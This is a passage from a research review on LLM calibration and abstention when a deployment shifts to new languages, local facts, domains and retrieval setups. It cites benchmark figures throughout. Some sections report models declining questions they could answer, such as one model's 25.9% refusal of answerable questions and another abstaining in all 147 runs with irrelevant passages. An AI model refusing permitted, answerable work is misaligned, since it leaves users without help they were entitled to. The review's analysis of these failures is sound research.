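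Other language models probably find a language model's translation easier because it stays close to the English wording. Human translators also make mistakes, so some of the extra loss on their versions may come from errors in the test. Neither version is quite what a company needs, because customers in Chennai do not write text translated from English. The study's overall figures probably understate the loss because they include the easier items.

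### General-purpose models outside English

A new language can degrade calibration more in general-purpose models than in decision models, and the models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on a multiple-choice exam that people had translated into 14 languages. Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in the other languages, where it was underconfident. A threshold set in English would hold back too many of its correct answers in those languages, which wastes reviewers' time but does not send extra errors to customers. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including English.

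The gap between English and other languages also varied widely between models. ECE rose from 0.158 in English to 0.212 in other languages for Qwen2.5, but only from 0.121 to 0.137 for its successor, Qwen3. Zhou and colleagues point out that Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages, up from 29 for Qwen2.5. This fits the idea that broader training helps, although Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text. Olmo3 was slightly better calibrated outside English, mainly because it was so badly calibrated in English.

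Discrimination fell more consistently, with AUROC lower outside English for all eight families, by between 6 and 16 points on a scale of 100. Llama 3's results in Yoruba show why this matters. Its ECE there was 0.082, the lowest for any language except English, but it answered only 27% of the questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Its confidence was appropriately low, but there were few correct answers for any confidence threshold to select. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises older studies that also found worse calibration in languages with little training text and in those structurally distant from English.

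Instruction tuning may be one reason calibration degrades in rarely used languages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, studied models on two benchmarks covering 29 and 42 languages. They found that instruction tuning on widely used languages could substantially raise models' confidence in rarely used ones while barely improving accuracy. They recommend *label smoothing*, which trains the model to leave a little probability on the other answers.

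Du and colleagues found almost the opposite for decision tuning. Before tuning, Gemma 4's confidence hardly changed between languages, although its accuracy did. Tuning made its confidence fall more in the languages where it was less accurate, while label smoothing worsened the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The findings may differ because decision tuning directly trains the probabilities of the available options, while instruction tuning mostly trains a model to write good responses.

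### Local facts

These tests all use the same questions in every language. A Marathi-speaking customer in the Indian state of Maharashtra may instead ask about something that English-language sources barely mention. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tried to separate the effect of changing the language from the effect of changing the subject. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 750 trivia questions in English and in Marathi translation, as well as 201 questions that three native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. One of the 201 was where in the city of Nashik a national tribunal halted tree felling in 2022.

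The models stated their confidence twice, first on seeing only the question and again after answering it. The ECE values were:

| | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

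Translation barely changed GPT-5.4's calibration and changed Claude's moderately. Local questions more than doubled GPT-5.4's calibration error and multiplied Claude's by five when the models gave their confidence before answering. Answering first reduced the error, but both models remained much worse calibrated than on trivia. Even after answering, AUROC on the local questions was only 0.579 for GPT-5.4 and 0.616 for Claude, so no confidence threshold would have separated right answers from wrong ones well.

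The result fits the earlier comparison of legal answers for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, in which errors were more common for the places that models probably know less about. But it comes from one small study of two models and one region, and the two question sets differ in more than locality. Native speakers graded the local answers and could give partial credit, while software matched the trivia answers against a list. The trivia comes from a public 2017 dataset, which the models may have seen in training. Some local questions may also be ambiguous, such as one that asks which city a party leader, who could easily have toured several, was touring in 2023.

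Kale acknowledges that locality alone may not explain the gap. Michael and colleagues found that difficulty alone makes models overconfident, and because Kale's paper gives no accuracy figures for the local questions, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from their being harder. The cause may not matter much to a company, because customers in a new region will ask the harder questions either way. But it matters for the repair, since labelled examples can correct a model's confidence on hard questions but cannot supply missing facts.

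### Financial text at three distances

Moving between kinds of text within one language can be even worse. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, to extract the names of people, organisations and places from US company filings. They then tested it on new filings, financial news and tweets. It made at least one mistake in 34.3% of sentences from filings, 58.8% of sentences from news and about 95% of tweets.

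On filings, when the system accepted only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence, fewer than 2% of those contained an error. On news, 15% to 25% of accepted sentences contained an error even when the system accepted few. On tweets, no measure of confidence found a usefully large group with few errors, almost entirely because the overall error rate was so high. If 95% of 300 tweets contain a mistake, only 15 are clean, so even with a perfect ranking, no threshold could accept more than 5% of the tweets without error.

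ECE was a poor indicator of this. On individual names, it was 0.36 for filings, 0.41 for news and 0.37 for tweets. The model was already badly overconfident on the text it was trained for, but a threshold still worked well there because the model's confidence scores ranked its predictions well.

The 95% figure comes from tweets on general topics, so it does not represent a financial company that starts reading financial social media. The tweets also contained about twice as many names per sentence as the filings or the news, which gave the model more chances to make a mistake. When counted by name instead of by sentence, the share of correct extractions was the same in news and tweets, at 31%. A version of the model with three times as many parameters made mistakes in 86% of the tweets. It was more accurate on news than on filings, though Zheng and colleagues trained it only once. How unfamiliar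 a text looks to a person evidently does not fully predict how badly a model will do on it.

### Medicine, law and customer service

Medicine has the most published evidence on calibration, and the results conflict. On clinical questions with varying degrees of uncertainty, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that GPT-5's confidence was slightly below its accuracy, while GPT-4o was overconfident. Open-weight models did much worse. A Mistral model was right about half the time, but its confidence was close to 100%.

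A model that does well on average can still be overconfident in one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most conditions, with average confidence between 75% and 85%. In moderate Alzheimer-type cases where signs of depression conflicted with signs of dementia, it was right in only four of nine trials, yet its confidence averaged 73%. Nine trials are too few to estimate its accuracy in such cases reliably.

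Two other studies had different results on how well confidence ranks answers in specialised subjects. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models on three sets of questions. Accuracy fell as the subject became more specialised, but a measure of how well confidence ranked the answers stayed stable. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that AUROC dropped to about 0.5, which is chance, on biedical questions under an extreme increase in difficulty. Both results can be true if ranking stays reliable under moderate changes but fails under severe ones. The second result would also rule out repairs that only rescale confidence.

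Switching to a specialist model may not improve calibration. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a general model with UltraMedical, a model specialised in medicine, on two tasks. UltraMedical was more overconfident on both, especially in its high-confidence answers, which are the ones that pass a confidence threshold.

Published calibration figures appear to be scarce for other industries, such as insurance and customer service, and for different groups of customers within one market. The comparison of legal answers in three cities counted errors but did not measure confidence. For customer service, the closest substitute is probably the intent-detection results in 14 languages. Benchmarks for customer-support software exist, but the banking one listed among Artificial Analysis's evaluations in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests whether the software completes a task,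 not calibration. An insurer entering a new market would have to measure calibration on its own queries.

### How often the newest models decline

For the newest models, independent benchmarks mostly measure abstention, which is related to calibration but simpler to test. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ask models for facts in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, without letting them search. The original set has 6,000 questions, and the prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and counts refusals as zero. It runs from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

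Models have improved quickly on the benchmark. At its launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

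Models with similar scores can behave very differently. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68% of all questions. If the main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 22% wrongly and declined only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, which works out at about 59% right, 5% wrong and the rest mostly declined. If a wrong answer costs a company as much as five reviews, each error cancels out four correct answers, so Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 40 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −20.

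Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of a model's failures in which it gives a wrong answer. The rate can mislead when read alone, because a model that declined every question would score zero. In September 2026, before the revision, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for a model with only one billion parameters.

These results are of little use for comparing subjects. Artificial Analysis shows how each model does in a subject relative to other models, so a reader can see which model does best in law but not whether models in general are less reliable in law than in medicine. *HalluHard* (2026) compared five subjects, including history, geography and science, and found no clear difference in how often models made things up in short answers. That is some evidence that the subject matters less than how obscure the question is.

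The length of the answer also seems to matter. In *HalluHard*, models declined far more often on short questions than when writing long, open-ended responses. In the benchmark's longer conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 gave false information in about 60% of cases without web search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, though newer models may do better. A model that declines to name an obscure statute when asked directly may still invent one partway through a page of advice.

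## What retrieval grounding repairs, and how it can raise confidence in wrong answers

*Retrieval grounding* can supply facts that a model lacks about a new segment. For each query, software searches a collection of documents and adds the best-matching passages to the query, and the model answers from them. When one of the passages contains the answer, accuracy rises sharply and confidence usually becomes more reliable. When none does, the model can do worse than it would with no documents at all, often without becoming less confident. Retrieval probably misses the answer more often in new segments, because the company built its documents and search for its existing customers.

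### From a document to a cited answer

Suppose a US tax-software company offers its assistant to Canadians. Before any customer asks a question, software splits the company's documents into short passages, or *chunks*. An *embedding model* then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The chunks and their lists form the *index*.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to resemble those used in industry and catalogues 16 types of error, some of which begin with the chunks. When the researchers asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the chunk with the answer because that chunk mentioned only "the country". The search could miss part of a Canadian tax guide for the same reason if the guide names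 the province only in a chapter heading. The catalogue leaves out faults in the documents themselves, which may well be the larger problem in a new segment, because the system cannot retrieve a Canadian guide that the company never added.

When a query arrives, the embedding model turns it into numbers too, and the search compares it with each chunk. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, $\mathbf{e}_q$ for the query and $\mathbf{e}_d$ for the chunk:

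$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_q \cdot \mathbf{e}_d}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_d\rVert}.$$

Many retrieval systems return a fixed number of the highest-scoring chunks, however low the scores are. If the index contains only American documents, a question about Canada therefore returns American passages instead of no results.

Unfamiliar vocabulary makes the search worse. A Canadian may ask about a "T4", the slip on which employers report wages, when the documents only mention the American "W-2". Leung and colleagues suggest rewriting queries to match the documents' vocabulary, or combining the embedding search with a keyword search. But if there are no Canadian documents to find, rewriting "T4" as "W-2" just helps the search find American rules instead.

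Many systems add a *reranker*, a second model that reads the candidates alongside the query and keeps the best. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was which of two defendants had the longer prison term. The search found both terms, but the reranker dropped the chunk with the eight-year term, and the model answered that the four-year term was longer.

Setiawan (2026) points out in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* that ranking favours passages on the right topic, whether or not they are true. Ranking also does not check whether a passage applies to the customer. An American page about home offices is on topic for a Canadian who works from home, and last year's price list matches a question about prices just as closely as this year's. Leung and colleagues recommend filtering by *metadata*, such as a document's source or section. Filtering by country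 and date would help exclude pages for the wrong country and outdated prices, if someone has labelled every document correctly.

The model then receives the passages with the question, and it may take missing information to mean that the answer is "none". When the test system was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, it replied that the company had raised nothing, although the passages did not cover fundraising. Similarly, a model that reads an American returns policy might tell a customer in Quebec that they have no rights beyond that policy.

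Finally, the system may attach a *citation*, usually a link to one of the passages. The link shows the customer where to look but does not prove that the passage supports the answer. In another example, the model's output about a hospital patient included a history of Parkinson's disease that was not in the retrieved records. A link to those records would have made the invented history look well supported.

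### What search can repair

Retrieval can help a great deal when the answer is written down somewhere. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which label many of their findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The models saw each statement without its label and had to predict the label. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label for 48.7% of the statements from memory and 89.3% with web search. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 45.0% to 88.3%.

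More reasoning did not produce a comparable gain. Flash reached its 45.0% with a short period of reasoning, but only 35.7% with a longer one and 41.7% with the longest. Its confidence in its predicted labels also became more excessive over part of that range. Reasoning models were well calibrated on the life-expectancy task, but reasoning cannot supply a label that the model has not seen.

The gain from search may have come from finding the answers themselves. The researchers collected sentences from IPCC reports that end with the confidence label in brackets, and the reports are online, so a search could find the original sentence along with its label. Lacombe and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. They conclude that access to evidence limits the models more than reasoning does, but the result may mostly show that a model can copy an answer once it finds it. That ability is still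 useful for a tenant in Sydney, because the text of the tenancy act is public, but the result is weak evidence about questions that no document answers directly. The task also measures agreement with experts' confidence, not whether the model's confidence in its own answers is accurate.

### Whether the passages are enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to separate failures of search from failures of the model. A question has *sufficient context* if the retrieved passages contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille.

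The definition of sufficient context does not require the answer to be correct, so software can apply it without knowing the answer. This also means that an outdated price list is sufficient context for a question about today's price. For a tax question that names no country, an American page should count as insufficient, because it doesn't show which country the customer means. A rater that assumes the customer is American could easily count the page as sufficient.

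Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as an *autorater*, a model that labels examples automatically. Given instructions and one worked example, it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, or all but about eight. The cases came from standard question-answering datasets, so the figure may not hold for insurance policies or local statutes.

They then tested leading models of 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the passages lacked enough information to answer the question, the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Adding passages also made them abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Part of that drop is desirable, since some passages contained the answer.

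Declining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Sometimes they could answer without the context, sometimes a passage supplied the one missing fact, and some questions had only two possible answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the model's own confidence with the autorater's yes-or-no label in a simple statistical model that predicts the risk of a wrong answer, and the system abstains when that risk is too high. Among the questions the system answered, the share answered correctly was 2–10% higher than when using confidence alone.

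The gain varied with the model and the test. For Gemma 27B, it exceeded 10% at low coverage on one set of questions, but the sufficiency label added nothing on another set, where the model got only 18.4% right. A company might also see little benefit in a segment where its model is weak.

### Newer models with incomplete documents

Later tests suggest that newer models still have the problem. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on documents with deliberate flaws. On tasks with several documents, even leading models were right less than half the time about whether to refuse. Larger models and longer reasoning did not help, but training did.

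Models also differ in the mistakes they make. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models filled gaps in the evidence with plausible but unsupported content. When documents contradicted each other, Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction and abstained every time. But it also declined 25.9% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test covered Japanese and English, and Claude's rate was about 15% in one language and 37% in the other, so a company cannot assume that a model will decline questions at the same rate in another language.

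Adding more documents to cover a new segment can also lead a model to make up more answers. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models with questions about things that appeared in the supplied documents and about things that did not exist. With about 128,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on using the documents correctly but made up answers to 30.4% of the questions about non-existent things. For most models, the rate of made-up answers rose as the text grew longer. It rose from 10.2% to 78.6% for GLM-4.6, but fell for one Qwen model.

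Most of these models are from 2025, and their successors may do better, as they do on *AA-Omniscience*. None of the figures is an error rate for a finished product in law, medicine or finance. A vendor's choice of documents, search method and instructions can change the result as much as the choice of model. Leung and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, among others, as evidence that deployed retrieval systems make errors. An error rate from one market would still be a weak guide to another with different documents, so a buyer needs to check a sample of the product's answers in the new segment.

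### How passages change confidence

Even one useful passage among many can greatly improve calibration. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave models with about 7 billion parameters different mixtures of useful and useless passages. The useless ones resembled the question in wording and meaning but did not contain the answer. Each model answered every question 16 times, and one measure of its confidence was the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

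| Passages supplied | Llama, English questions | Qwen, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| Ten, none useful | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| Ten, one useful | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| Twenty, one useful | 0.028 | 0.075 |

Increasing the number of passages from ten to twenty made almost no difference as long as one was useful. When none of the passages were useful, both scores were worse than with no passages at all, though only slightly for Qwen.

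Other ways of measuring confidence gave different results. When Llama stated its confidence along with its answer, useless passages improved its Brier score from 0.445 to 0.139. Two measures based on the similarity of the 16 responses got worse when a useful passage was present. All the scores leave out questions the model declined to answer, so a model can also look better calibrated because it has stopped answering some questions.

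The effect on the answers themselves was clearer. Without passages, Qwen declined 3% of the Chinese questions, and 41% of the answers it gave were correct. With ten useless passages, it declined 36%, and only 17% of the answers it gave were correct. It also declined more than a third of the questions it could usually answer from memory. With one useful passage among the ten, it declined none and got 86% right.

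In practice, a search often returns a mixture. If the tax company adds a few Canadian guides to its American index, a question may bring back one Canadian passage and two American ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested this kind of situation. They gave two models with 8 billion parameters a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two others. The extra passages were irrelevant, related to the topic but insufficient, or in support of a different answer. Compared with the correct passage alone, the changes were as follows, with the Llama model first and the DeepSeek model second:

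| Extra passages | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Rose | Rose moderately | Fell 8.6% and 15.7% |
| Related but insufficient | Rose | Rose | Fell 4.6% and 10.7% |
| Contradicting | About level | Rose 31.6% and 35.1% | Fell 9.1% and 16.1% |

The irrelevant and related passages added no evidence for the answer but made the models more confident. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models treat additional text as additional support. When passages contradicted each other, the models seem to have picked one answer and stated it about as confidently as they would have without the conflict. Such conflicts are probably common, since Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of the contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information.

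The extra passages were synthetic, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both models were small. But calibration was also poor when the passages came from an ordinary Wikipedia search. In that test, each of four models had an average ECE above 0.4 across four sets of questions.

Liu and colleagues reduced these errors by training models to judge each passage before stating their confidence. About 2,000 training examples lowered average ECE by about 11 points on a scale of 100. Under one of their rules, the model should disregard passages that contradict each other and rely on its own knowledge. This makes sense for general trivia but is a poor fit for new segments. A model that knows American tax law best would tend to choose the American answer, even when the correct Canadian guide is among the passages.

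### When a passage supports the wrong answer

Telling a model to abstain works well when the documents lack an answer but badly when they contain a wrong one. Setiawan tested both cases with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. To create a misleading passage, software replaced the correct answer in a real passage with a plausible alternative, such as Anne Archer for the singer Tami Lynn. The altered passage then appeared among four passages that did not contain the correct answer.

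When explicitly told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when a misleading passage was present. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. The highest answer rate was 74.3%, for Llama on one set of questions.

Setiawan compared five methods. The table shows how often the models answered when they should have abstained, and how often they answered when all the passages were good:

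| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, with reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check of passages against that answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Having the model reason first helped little because it considered whether the passages contained enough information. They did, but the information was wrong. A passage that gives an American tax rule or an old price can mislead the model in the same way, because it is fluent, on topic and complete.

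The last two methods abstain when the model's confident answer from memory, without documents, conflicts with the retrieved passages. This stopped most misleading answers. But when the passages were good, the direct comparison also abstained on half of the questions that the models had answered correctly under the simple instruction, and the passage check abstained on 31%.

Both methods are likely to work worst in a new segment. If the model does not know the subject, it has no confident answer to compare with the passages, so the system falls back on the retrieved answer. This happened on one set of questions with the smallest model, which declined to answer 95% of them without documents. The check also finds no conflict when the model's memory and the retrieved passage are wrong in the same way, for example when a model asked about another country knows only the American rule and is given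 an American page.

Setiawan presents these two methods as diagnostic tests, not products. The experiments do not show how the largest current models would behave. They also cover only cases where one bad passage appears among others that lack the answer, so nothing in the documents could correct it.

Several bad passages do more damage than one. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with up to three retrieved passages altered. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with the original passages, it no longer answered 36% correctly when one passage was altered, 54% when two were and 72% when all three were. In many of these cases, it abstained rather than repeating the false claim. It repeated an altered place or number in about 15% of runs but almost never repeated a false negation. If the same holds elsewhere, outdated prices and foreign tax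 rates would be among the riskier errors in an index.

### When a model ignores what it knows

Many companies try to prevent invented answers by telling the model to use only the retrieved documents. In Fasolino's test, the model followed that instruction so strictly that it withheld correct answers it could give from memory. For example, it could answer without passages that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with the retrieved passages it replied that it did not have enough information. It answered 77.6% of questions correctly with unaltered passages, compared with 83.7% when it had no passages and was allowed to use its memory. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it abstained in all 147 runs.

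The six-point difference is weak evidence that documents reduce accuracy. The test had only 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known subjects, and the two conditions used different instructions. The 147 abstentions are more convincing, because the same model could clearly have answered many of the questions correctly.

Sticking to the documents can also reduce accuracy when the evidence is good. In one condition of *MisleadQA* (2026), six models chose the correct answer 98.7% of the time under ordinary instructions. When the instructions emphasised staying faithful to the supplied context, this fell to 91.3%. The new prompt also changed the rules for abstaining and using outside knowledge, so the test does not show which change caused the drop.

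The right instruction probably depends on the segment. In the home segment, where the model knows a lot, relying only on documents loses many correct answers. In a new segment, the model's memory may consist mostly of the home segment's rules, and ignoring it may be worth losing some correct answers. But if the index is thin, customers will get many refusals. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tried a compromise: the system first checks how confident the model is without documents, and lets it use its own knowledge when that confidence is high. When only useless passages were available, a system with a single confidence threshold refused 77% of the questions the model could answer, and the compromise cut this to 28%. In a new segment, it carries the same risk as Liu and colleagues' rule, because a model can be confident about the wrong country's law.

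### What to check in a new segment

A company can take a sample of real queries from the new segment and check whether its index has a current document that answers each one for the right place and product, and whether the search finds that document. Suppose the index has the right document for 80% of 1,000 queries, and the search finds it for 90% of those. The model gets a useful passage for 720 queries and none for the other 280.

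If the error rates that Zhou, Huang and colleagues measured for Qwen roughly hold here, the 720 queries would produce about 99 wrong answers. Of the other 280, the model would decline about 102 and answer 178, 148 of them incorrectly. Just over a quarter of the queries would therefore produce 60% of the errors. Better search can help with only 80 of those 280 queries, because the company doesn't have the documents needed for the other 200 and has to obtain them.

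The next step is to check whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer each query. An autorater can label far more queries than people can, but it needs to know the customer's country and the date, and the company should compare its labels with human labels from the new segment. A false passage can still count as sufficient, so someone also has to keep the documents correct and up to date.

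The last check is whether each citation supports the claim attached to it. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that partly automates this check. The system first keeps only the passages that are likely to come from the correct source, then estimates whether the answer agrees with them. It detects up to 77% of inconsistent answers, but it cannot catch an answer that accurately repeats an outdated price or another country's rule. Catching those errors requires checking whether the cited passage applies to the customer, and a reviewer who sees only the same passages may not be able to tell.

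## Which uncertainty signals survive a change of segment

After a model answers, software can compare the threshold with a number taken from the model's output probabilities, its stated confidence, the agreement among repeated answers, or a classifier applied to its internal state. Signals that a company fits to home-segment data often do well there but lose much of their advantage when the segment changes. Signals that need no fitting change less, but most are weak to begin with. Agreement among many sampled answers is the strongest of these, but it takes the most computation and fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

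### Token probabilities

The simplest signal combines the probabilities that the model gave to the $T$ tokens of its answer, usually as their geometric mean:

$$c = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}.$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its confidence is the cube root of their product, or 0.71. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long.

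The calculation takes almost no compute, but the provider has to supply the probabilities. For example, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could not get them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in *I-CALM*. A variant prompts the model to say whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes", which takes one short extra pass.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is. If an American tax rule appeared many times in a model's training data, the model will give the rule's wording a high probability even when the customer is Canadian. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested token probabilities as a confidence signal in nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. ECE was 0.102 on mathematics problems and 0.293 on factual questions. Using only the tokens of the final answer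 raised ECE to 0.147 and 0.445, probably because the model is almost certain to write down whatever conclusion its reasoning has reached, right or wrong.

### Stated confidence before and after answering

Any model that produces text can state a confidence figure, so this signal is available from every provider. It takes a few extra tokens, or a second response if the software requests it after the answer. A figure stated before the answer estimates whether the model can solve that sort of question, and a company could use it to send the question elsewhere before paying for an answer. A figure stated afterwards can also take the reasoning and the answer into account, and in the Marathi study it was better calibrated on local questions.

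Without special training, stated confidence did worse than token probabilities in Zollo and colleagues' tests, with an ECE of 0.135 on mathematics and 0.401 on factual questions. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state an early and a later confidence figure, each with its own target. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the early figure is 0.75 in all eight. The target for the later figure is 1 in the six correct attempts and 0 in the other two. The closer each figure is to its target, measured by squared distance, the more reward the model earns. It also earns a reward for correct answers, because otherwise it could score well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

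The training used only mathematics problems with numerical answers. Finlay and colleagues then tested two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on new mathematics problems and on three unfamiliar question sets: GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The results for the later figure were:

| Question set | 7B: ECE untrained | 7B: ECE trained | 7B: AUROC trained | 30B: ECE untrained | 30B: ECE trained | 30B: AUROC trained |
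|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

Calibration improved everywhere, including on subjects not covered in training, but discrimination did not always improve. On GPQA, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.584 before training and 0.585 after, so its confidence became more realistic but was no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

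SimpleQA is the hardest case, because both models answered only about 5% of its questions correctly. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the trained models' average confidence was still about 35% and 45%. Stating 5% for every answer would have given a lower ECE and Brier score, but it would not have helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A segment full of obscure local facts may resemble SimpleQA more than TriviaQA.

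A company that tests only on familiar data could choose a method that transfers badly. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the smaller model became slightly better calibrated on mathematics, the familiar domain, with an ECE of 0.024 instead of 0.028. But the swap worsened both models' calibration on all three unfamiliar sets. For the larger model on TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.111 to 0.256.

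Rewarding only correct answers also worsened calibration, raising the larger model's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.298 to 0.418. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training damages calibration. All of these tests change the subject but stay in English, so they don't show how well calibrated the trained confidence would be in another language, such as Tamil.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Software can also put the same question to a model several times and check how far the answers agree. Suppose a Canadian employee asks when their tax return is due, and the model's five answers are "April 30", "30 April", "the end of April", "April 15" and "15 April". As strings of text, all five are different. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, first groups the answers that have the same meaning, with a second model checking whether each answer implies the other. This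 leaves one group of three answers and one of two. If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g = -0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}.$$

The entropy would be zero if all five answers had the same meaning and 2.32 if all five had different meanings. The value of 0.97 therefore reflects a disagreement in meaning, here between the Canadian and American deadlines. But if the model had answered "15 April" all five times, the entropy would have been zero even though the answer was wrong. This is a particular danger in a new segment, where the home segment's rule may be the only one the model knows well.

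A company has to convert entropy to a probability before comparing it with a threshold such as 0.8. The share of sampled answers that agree is easier to use and needs only the model's text, but five samples cost about five times as much as one.

Zollo and colleagues generated 100 samples per question and measured how often the samples agreed. This agreement rate had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.655 for token probabilities and 0.635 for stated confidence. Its expected calibration error was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions, which suggests that the samples agreed on a wrong fact more often than on a wrong calculation.

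To avoid generating 100 samples, they developed BASC, which generates two answers to each of several hundred questions and records whether they agree. A single comparison is very noisy, but this averages out over many questions. If the first answers to 100 questions have similar token probabilities and the second answer matches the first for 70 of them, BASC gives answers with similar token probabilities a confidence of about 0.7. After this preparation, the model answers each customer only once. Another version replaces the token probabilities with a classifier that learns to predict agreement from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

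Neither version requires labelled answers, so a company can use either one in a new market where it has only queries. However, BASC calibrates confidence against how often the model's answers agree with each other, rather than how often they are correct. If a model's answers agree 70% of the time and are right 50% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 is 20 points too high, and collecting more queries will not correct it.

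To test BASC under shift, Zollo and colleagues prepared it on one question set and applied it to another. The ECE values were:

| Signal | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, other set | Factual questions, same set | Factual questions, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
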